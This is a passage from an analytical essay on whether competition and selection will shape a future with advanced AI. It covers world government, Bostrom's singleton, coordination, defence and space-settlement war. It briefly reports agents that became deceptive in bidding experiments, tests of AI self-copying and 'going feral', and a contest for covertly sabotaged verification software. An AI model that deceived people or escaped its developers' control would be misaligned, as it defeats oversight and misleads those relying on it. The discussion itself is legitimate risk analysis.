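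In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry agrees with Müller and colleagues that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction, but thinks the ecosystem scenario is further away than they suggest. He repeated the point in *PNAS* that July, according to prior probability, in *Is evolvable AI a threat?*. The examples of evolving AI that Müller and colleagues discuss are still mostly the work of breeders. *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* (The Brighter Side of News) describes developers, benchmarks and test environments as the main influences on them.

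The experimental evidence is suggestive at best. In the bidding contests described earlier, agents whose only goal was to win became very deceptive. This result supports Hendrycks's claim about what competition rewards, but it also supports Boudry and Friederich, because the experimenters set the goal. Tests of self-copying are evidence about whether AI systems could go feral, but not about what they would then evolve into.

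Both sides could be right about different things. A company may have complete control over its AI systems and still have little choice about which ones to keep, because it would lose customers to its rivals if it chose differently. The systems would then be domesticated, but market competition, rather than humanity, would determine which ones were kept.

### How far does the comparison with AI training go?

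Developers train an AI system by scoring its behaviour and adjusting the system to score better. If the score leaves out something they care about, the system may learn to score well in ways they dislike. Competition shapes a civilisation in a similar way. Firms that make a profit expand, parties that win votes govern, and states that win wars gain land. Profit, votes and territory serve as the score, and people may lose whatever these measures leave out.

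The comparison between a misaligned civilisation and a misaligned AI is weakest on the question of whose goal counts. A company that trains a chatbot can say, at least roughly, what it was trying to make, but nobody set out to make a civilisation. Assadi instead uses the wishes of whoever was dominant beforehand, and Kulveit and colleagues use what human beings in general want. On Hanson's view, nobody needs to hold the goal, because survival is both what selection favours and the standard for judging cultures. He complains that selection for survival now hardly affects cultures.

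People can change what competition rewards. A tax on pollution makes clean factories more profitable, much as AI developers can change a training score that rewards the wrong behaviour. But lawmakers, unlike developers, are themselves subject to competition, because they have to win elections and protect their country from rivals. Developers can also test a system before releasing it and go back to an earlier version if it fails. Nobody can return a civilisation to an earlier state, although countries can try different laws and copy the ones that work.

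The preferences by which people judge a civilisation can change as well. If an AI system could rewrite its developers' preferences during training, their approval at the end would be little evidence that it was aligned. Culture also changes everyone's preferences, so satisfying people's present wants is weak evidence that a civilisation has developed as they would once have wanted.

Suppose engineers solved technical alignment, so that every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. This would prevent many of the deceptive and uncontrollable systems that Hendrycks fears, except where an owner wanted one, but the owners would still compete. A loyal AI working for the owner of a fish farm on the polluted lake described earlier might correctly advise him to remove his filter. A loyal AI working for a government might advise it to spend less on citizens whose work it no longer needed. Kulveit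 and colleagues warn that societies can drift away from human interests even while each AI system follows its instructions.

Loyal AI would still help a good deal. It could warn people that they were losing influence and help the fish farmers negotiate and enforce an agreement. But it would help each owner in proportion to what they already had, so people with no wealth or votes would gain little. It would also not help values such as a refusal to deceive, which are at a disadvantage even when their holders plan perfectly.

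Loyal AI might even make matters worse by Hanson's standard. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI companions can offer patience and affection that many people can't find elsewhere. If people with such companions were happier but raised fewer children, the companions would be giving them what they wanted while making their culture less likely to last.

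## What could stop selection, and at what cost?

Even if AI systems were perfectly loyal, their owners would still compete. Assadi thinks three things could stop that competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a defensive advantage so large that nobody has to keep up with rivals. He finds it hard to see how humanity could choose its future without at least one of them.

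### World government

The sociologist Max Weber defined a state as the community that successfully claims a monopoly on legitimate violence within a territory. Assadi extends this to a government over all of human civilisation, including any part in space. Such a government could ban practices that bring an advantage but almost nobody wants. In the example of the polluted lake, it could order all 100 fish farms to use filters. It might also choose badly or do nothing, so Assadi claims only that it would make a chosen future possible.

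Countries might form such a government voluntarily. The International Atomic Energy Agency can offer or withhold help with civilian nuclear power, but it can't use force against a state that defies it. If international bodies gained that ability, they would become a world government. A new religion or ideology might also unite countries unexpectedly. Assadi points out that in the year 600, someone wondering whether one state would come to rule the Middle East and North Africa would probably have considered the Persian and Byzantine empires and missed the rise of Islam.

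One country might also conquer the rest. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%, and a similar jump by a country that started at 15% might give it nearly all of the world's output. An economic lead might not be enough, since North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's output but far more than a twentieth of its influence, because of its nuclear weapons and artillery. But a nuclear power might not need an economic lead if it alone could block nuclear missiles.

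No state has ever ruled the world, though the largest political units have grown over time, from foraging bands to superpowers, and this trend might suggest that a world state comes next. Such a state might not last. If it survived for a million years and the Earth stayed habitable for another billion, it would have governed for a thousandth of that billion years.

### Changing what is fit

A world government would still need a policy, and Bostrom considers two: preventing unwanted types from arising, and changing the environment so that they don't win. He thinks prevention can only play a supporting role. Error correction would stop copying mistakes, but people also change as they grow up, learn and enhance their minds. Preventing every dangerous change might require what he calls a "fossilized world", with no personal experiments and no social reform. And some people alive today would already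 make the sacrifices that competition rewards.

He would rather tax the traits that threaten to take over and subsidise the ones worth keeping. Banning uploads from outsourcing parts of their minds would be wasteful, because outsourcing is the most efficient way to do many jobs. With a tax, they would still outsource the jobs where it helped most.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that outsourcers and eudaemonic agents each own half of a country's wealth. The outsourcers' wealth grows by 5% a year and the eudaemonic agents' by 3%. Without a tax, the eudaemonic agents' share falls to 1% in about 239 years. If the government taxes the outsourcers 1% of their wealth each year and gives the money to the eudaemonic agents, both groups' wealth grows by 4% a year and their shares stay equal.

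The same numbers show why Bostrom thinks local action fails. A neighbouring country made up entirely of outsourcers grows at 5%. If the two countries start out equally rich, the taxing country will own less than 1% of their combined wealth after 500 years, because the tax stops selection between groups inside the country but not selection between countries. Protecting a smaller group slows the decline. If eudaemonic agents own 10% of the country's wealth, a tax of 0.2% keeps their share steady, and after 500 years the country still has 28% of the combined wealth. But any lasting gap in growth will eventually have the same result. The argument fails only if eudaemonic agents contribute as much to growth as the agents who would replace them.

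Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution, because it has no outside competitors. He suggests that it could be a democracy, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance, or even a widely shared moral code that included its own enforcement. It could leave most people's lives alone. It could also tolerate agents that nobody values for their own sake, such as unconscious robots that own property, if those agents made everyone else richer.

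A singleton might also emerge from a war. Bostrom doubts that eudaemonic agents would all fight on one side, and expects shifting alliances that include both eudaemonic and non-eudaemonic agents. If the members of the winning alliance could bind themselves to it permanently, its eudaemonic members would stay safe. He regards war as a destructive and risky way to reach a singleton that people could create without one.

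### Once settlers have left

A singleton that spread across space would have to keep control of colonies it could hardly reach. Bostrom suggests building a basic desire to obey the singleton's laws into every colonist it sends. One law would require colonists to give their offspring the same desire, and checks would become stricter as technology improved.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that some colony in the first generation breaks away. If the chance per generation stays at 1%, the probability of at least one breakaway within 100 generations is 63%. If better checks halve that chance every generation, the total probability never exceeds about 2%.

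The singleton must do this before anyone leaves. If colonists set out at 90% of the speed of light and the government passes a new law a century later, news of it will take 900 years to catch up with them. At 99% it will take 9,900 years. Even then the government can only ask them to obey, because police ships would be as unlikely to catch them as on Hanson's frontier. Bostrom therefore suggests that a singleton could postpone large-scale settlement until it had the technology to guarantee its own stability. Some distant galaxies would move out of reach while it waited.

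### Agreements among rivals

Rivals can sometimes restrain themselves without a ruler. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided their waters into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each fisher moved one spot along every day, and the fishers watched for cheats themselves. Assadi takes this case from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. He also cites the international campaign to limit CFCs, which damage the ozone layer.

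Great powers find this harder, partly because they hide information from each other. For example, if a country tries to prove that its nuclear weapons would survive an attack, it may make them easier to attack. Great powers may also be unable to trust each other's promises. Suppose two countries agree that one of them would have a 60% chance of winning a war, so they split the disputed land 60–40. The stronger country can then use its new land to demand more. The weaker one can foresee this, so it may fight while it still has a chance.

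Technology might help with both problems. Some cryptographic methods can prove a claim without revealing anything else, and reliable lie detectors would let leaders show that they meant what they said. Countries could also leave deposits that they would lose if they were caught breaking a treaty. If cheating is worth 10 to a country and inspectors would catch it half the time, a deposit of more than 20 will deter it. But no country owns enough to deposit when cheating could win it control of the whole long-term future.

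More speculatively, rivals could jointly build "treaty bots", robots that enforce an agreement on their own. Assadi warns that one side might secretly sabotage the design. A 2015 programming contest asked for software that would appear to verify nuclear warheads honestly but could be fooled. The winning program looked harmless but would have accepted an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead. Some futurists expect advanced AIs to avoid such problems by reading each other's code. Assadi is unconvinced, because if these AIs resemble today's neural networks, their code may be as hard for them to understand as our brains are for us.

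Agreement would also be easier if people wanted more similar things. Many political disputes may be about facts, which better research could settle, and moral views might converge as people thought about them longer. Greater wealth could help too, because people who are already rich gain less from taking their neighbours' property. But this effect depends on human psychology, and future minds might always want more. Locusts would never have enough, so other powers would have to restrain them by force. Even a successful agreement could fail later if deception improved faster than inspection, or if some parties came to want different things.

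### Defensive advantage

A strong defensive advantage would let a community ignore its competitors without losing its land. Assadi gives the Andaman Islands, in the Indian Ocean, as a possible precedent. For a long time farmers couldn't reach such remote islands, so foragers there kept their way of life. Better ships ended this natural protection.

Territory in space might eventually become safe. Distance favours defenders, and Sandberg argues that defenders could threaten to destroy whatever an invader came for. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another completely. Until their territory is safe, though, communities would have to compete hard enough to hold it, and put off enjoying it. Assadi is unsure whether people would be patient enough.

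A secure border stops only competition from outside. Groups within the border could still outcompete each other, so each community would need its own taxes or agreements. These would work locally, since Bostrom's objection to local action assumes that faster-growing neighbours can eventually take over, which a secure border would prevent. A strong defence also protects bad governments. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk pointed out that if defence were easy, nobody could fight a just war to free the victims of a cruel regime in another star system.

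### A lower bound

Assadi turns his three safeguards into a calculation:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

If each safeguard has an even chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed, the result is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%.

The chance that each later safeguard fails depends on whether the earlier ones failed. If countries have failed to form a government, that is some evidence that they are bad at cooperating, so they are more likely to fail at coordination too. If each of the three safeguards had a 20% chance of failing regardless of the others, the chance that all three fail would be 0.8%, but it rises to 5% if the later two each have a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed.

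The product is a lower bound only if an evolutionary future is inevitable without the safeguards. It may not be, because competition might produce what people would have chosen anyway, or conditions might keep changing too fast for any type to take over. If there is only a 60% chance that an evolutionary future follows when all three safeguards are missing, the 12.5% falls to 7.5%.

The true probability could also be higher than the bound, because people might have a safeguard and not use it. If this happened in 20% of the other cases, it would add 17.5 percentage points, for a total of 25%. All these figures assume that humanity survives and keeps control of its AI systems for long enough. If there is a 20% chance that it doesn't, Assadi's adjustment lowers the original 12.5% to 10%.

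### Would settling space lead to war?

If no authority can govern distant colonies, it might be safer not to found them. The Nautilus essay *Why we should think twice about colonizing space* (Torres, 2018) argues that settlement could make human extinction more likely. Colonists on different worlds would evolve and redesign themselves into separate species, with their own languages, religions and ways of thinking. They might not understand each other's intentions, or even believe that the others were conscious. Each would arm in self-defence, and its neighbours would take this as preparation for an attack and arm in response. In international relations this is called the security dilemma, and it can lead to war even if everyone wants peace.

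The philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought people could escape such fear by submitting to a common ruler, which he called Leviathan. Torres doubts that any ruler could act quickly enough across space. A ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take about 82 years to reach the star Gliese 581, and news of its arrival would take another 20 years to return. Torres also doubts that threats of retaliation would keep the peace. Among billions of species, a victim might not know who had attacked it, and a powerful enough weapon might leave nobody to retaliate. A species that feared a future attack would then have a reason to strike first.

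In an academic version of the argument, Torres concludes that the longer humanity delays settlement, the better. The philosopher John Danaher examines that version in *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2018). He thinks it shows at most that nobody could rule out a catastrophic war. He expects isolation to make war less likely, because colonies that share no resources and rarely communicate have little to fight about, even if they have become very different.

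The risk of war depends on how many colonies there are and how many others each can fight. Among 1,000 colonies there are 499,500 pairs. If each pair had a one-in-a-million chance of war per century, a war would start about every 200 years. If colonies could fight only their ten nearest neighbours, there would be about 5,000 pairs and a war about every 20,000 years. Isolation would therefore make wars about 100 times rarer, but there would still be wars over millions of years, so a lot depends on how far each war could spread.

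In the published reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, Cirkovic (2018) calls Torres's picture "largely flawed". He argues that defenders of a star system would have an overwhelming advantage because attackers would face huge delays and supply problems. Like Sandberg, he thinks defenders who were losing could destroy what the attackers wanted, and he adds that attackers could find billions of undefended stars elsewhere. He also doubts that anyone could build a weapon to destroy a galaxy. Pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take more energy than converting 3,000 Suns entirely into energy would release, and the destruction would take tens of millions of years.

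*Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* also argues that Torres treats very different kinds of settlement alike. Messages take minutes or hours within the solar system. They take years or decades between nearby stars, a delay Cirkovic compares to those in ancient empires. Only much larger settlements would have the delays of thousands or millions of years that could make government impossible. This is a strong objection to using Torres's argument against a colony on Mars, but not to using it against settling the galaxy.

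Cirkovic is less convincing when he argues that advanced minds would leave aggression behind along with natural selection. Selection can act on software too. He relies on this point himself a few pages later, when he says that a machine that wanted spaceships would defeat one that wanted paperclips and fill the universe with its own values.

He also argues that people will become more diverse even if they stay on Earth, so anyone who fears diversity would have to support repression here too. Torres can answer that people on Earth live close enough together to share a government. Finally, he argues that if aliens exist, staying at home would leave space to them and leave humanity defenceless against any that were aggressive. That would be a serious drawback, but only if such aliens exist.

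In *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, Gottlieb (2023) takes neither side. He argues that whether preventing extinction or preventing vast suffering should take priority depends partly on whether the future is likely to contain more good than bad. Someone who expects colonies to be mostly happy will therefore accept a greater risk of war than someone who doesn't.

### The costs of control

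The powers that could stop harmful competition could also support a tyranny. Bostrom, who makes the case for a singleton, warns that creating one could allow an oppressive regime to become global and permanent. In a passage that Assadi quotes, Caplan explains why such a regime might be unusually stable. Its rulers would have no free society to compare it with, and so no direct evidence that people could live better. They could also let science and the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone. Caplan adds that stagnation might help them, because avoiding all change is easier than working out which changes are dangerous.

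A well-meaning world government could stagnate too. Hanson compares governments to firms, legal systems and software, which all seem to decay with age. Competition normally replaces old firms with new ones, but a world government would have no competitors to replace it.

Its mistakes might also last for ever. Suppose it subsidised conscious minds but used a faulty test for consciousness. It would subsidise some minds that felt nothing and tax some that were conscious. Among several independent societies, one might use a better test. But competition alone might not correct the mistake, since a society with a faulty test could be just as powerful as one with a good one.

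Restraint could also leave a civilisation weak against outsiders, as Carlsmith accepted in the case of aliens. Assadi credits Lukas Finnveden with pointing out that the whole problem returns each time civilisations from different planets meet. A civilisation that limited only harmful contests among its own members could at least keep improving its defences.

Whether control is worth the risk depends on what competition would produce. Suppose control would lead either to a good outcome worth 100 or to tyranny worth −50, while free competition would be worth 30. Control then has the higher expected value if the chance of tyranny is below about 47%. If free competition would be worth 80, that chance must be below about 13%.

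### How much control?

A civilisation might avoid most of these drawbacks by banning only the worst competitors. A member of Carlsmith's audience suggested allowing every kind of value except the locusts'. Carlsmith thought this might work if locusts were the only serious threat, but said one would first have to check the other ways good agents can be at a disadvantage. Broader control might include limits on reproduction, space settlement, new technology and military power.

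Even a narrow ban might require very wide powers to enforce. If inspectors catch 99.9% of attempts to create locusts, ten in every 10,000 will still succeed. If defenders have a strong advantage over attackers, those ten groups could keep only the territory they reached first. Otherwise, a single group might eventually take everything, so inspectors would have to examine every colony and perhaps every mind.

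The ban's scope is also hard to define. Another audience member pointed out that the first locusts would probably be only half-locusts. Selection would favour agents just within whatever limit the law set.

Carlsmith compares eliminating future rivals to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so they couldn't overthrow him. He finds the idea frightening and isn't sure such control is possible. Still, he thinks the best futures would probably require restraining competition a good deal, at least competition from locusts. When a listener remarked that this sounded like how liberal democracies already limit capitalism, he agreed that his view was not very different.

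Others would keep much more competition. One commenter on the talk was not convinced that people must freeze human values for ever to stop value from disappearing, and thought the right level of competition was probably far higher than most people would find comfortable. Hanson, who worries about cultural drift, leans the same way because he thinks selection on cultures is already too weak. Both views are easier to accept if one expects the winners to have lives worth living.

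Another reason for caution, according to Assadi, is that trying to stop value erosion may achieve little. He measures tractability by how much the best achievable effort would reduce the probability of value erosion. If that effort cut the probability from 12.5% to 12%, for example, it would gain only half a percentage point. Value erosion is most likely if competition shapes history more than decisions do, but in that case a decision to prevent it is also less likely to work. He suggests that coordination among many powers may be a more promising goal than a world government.
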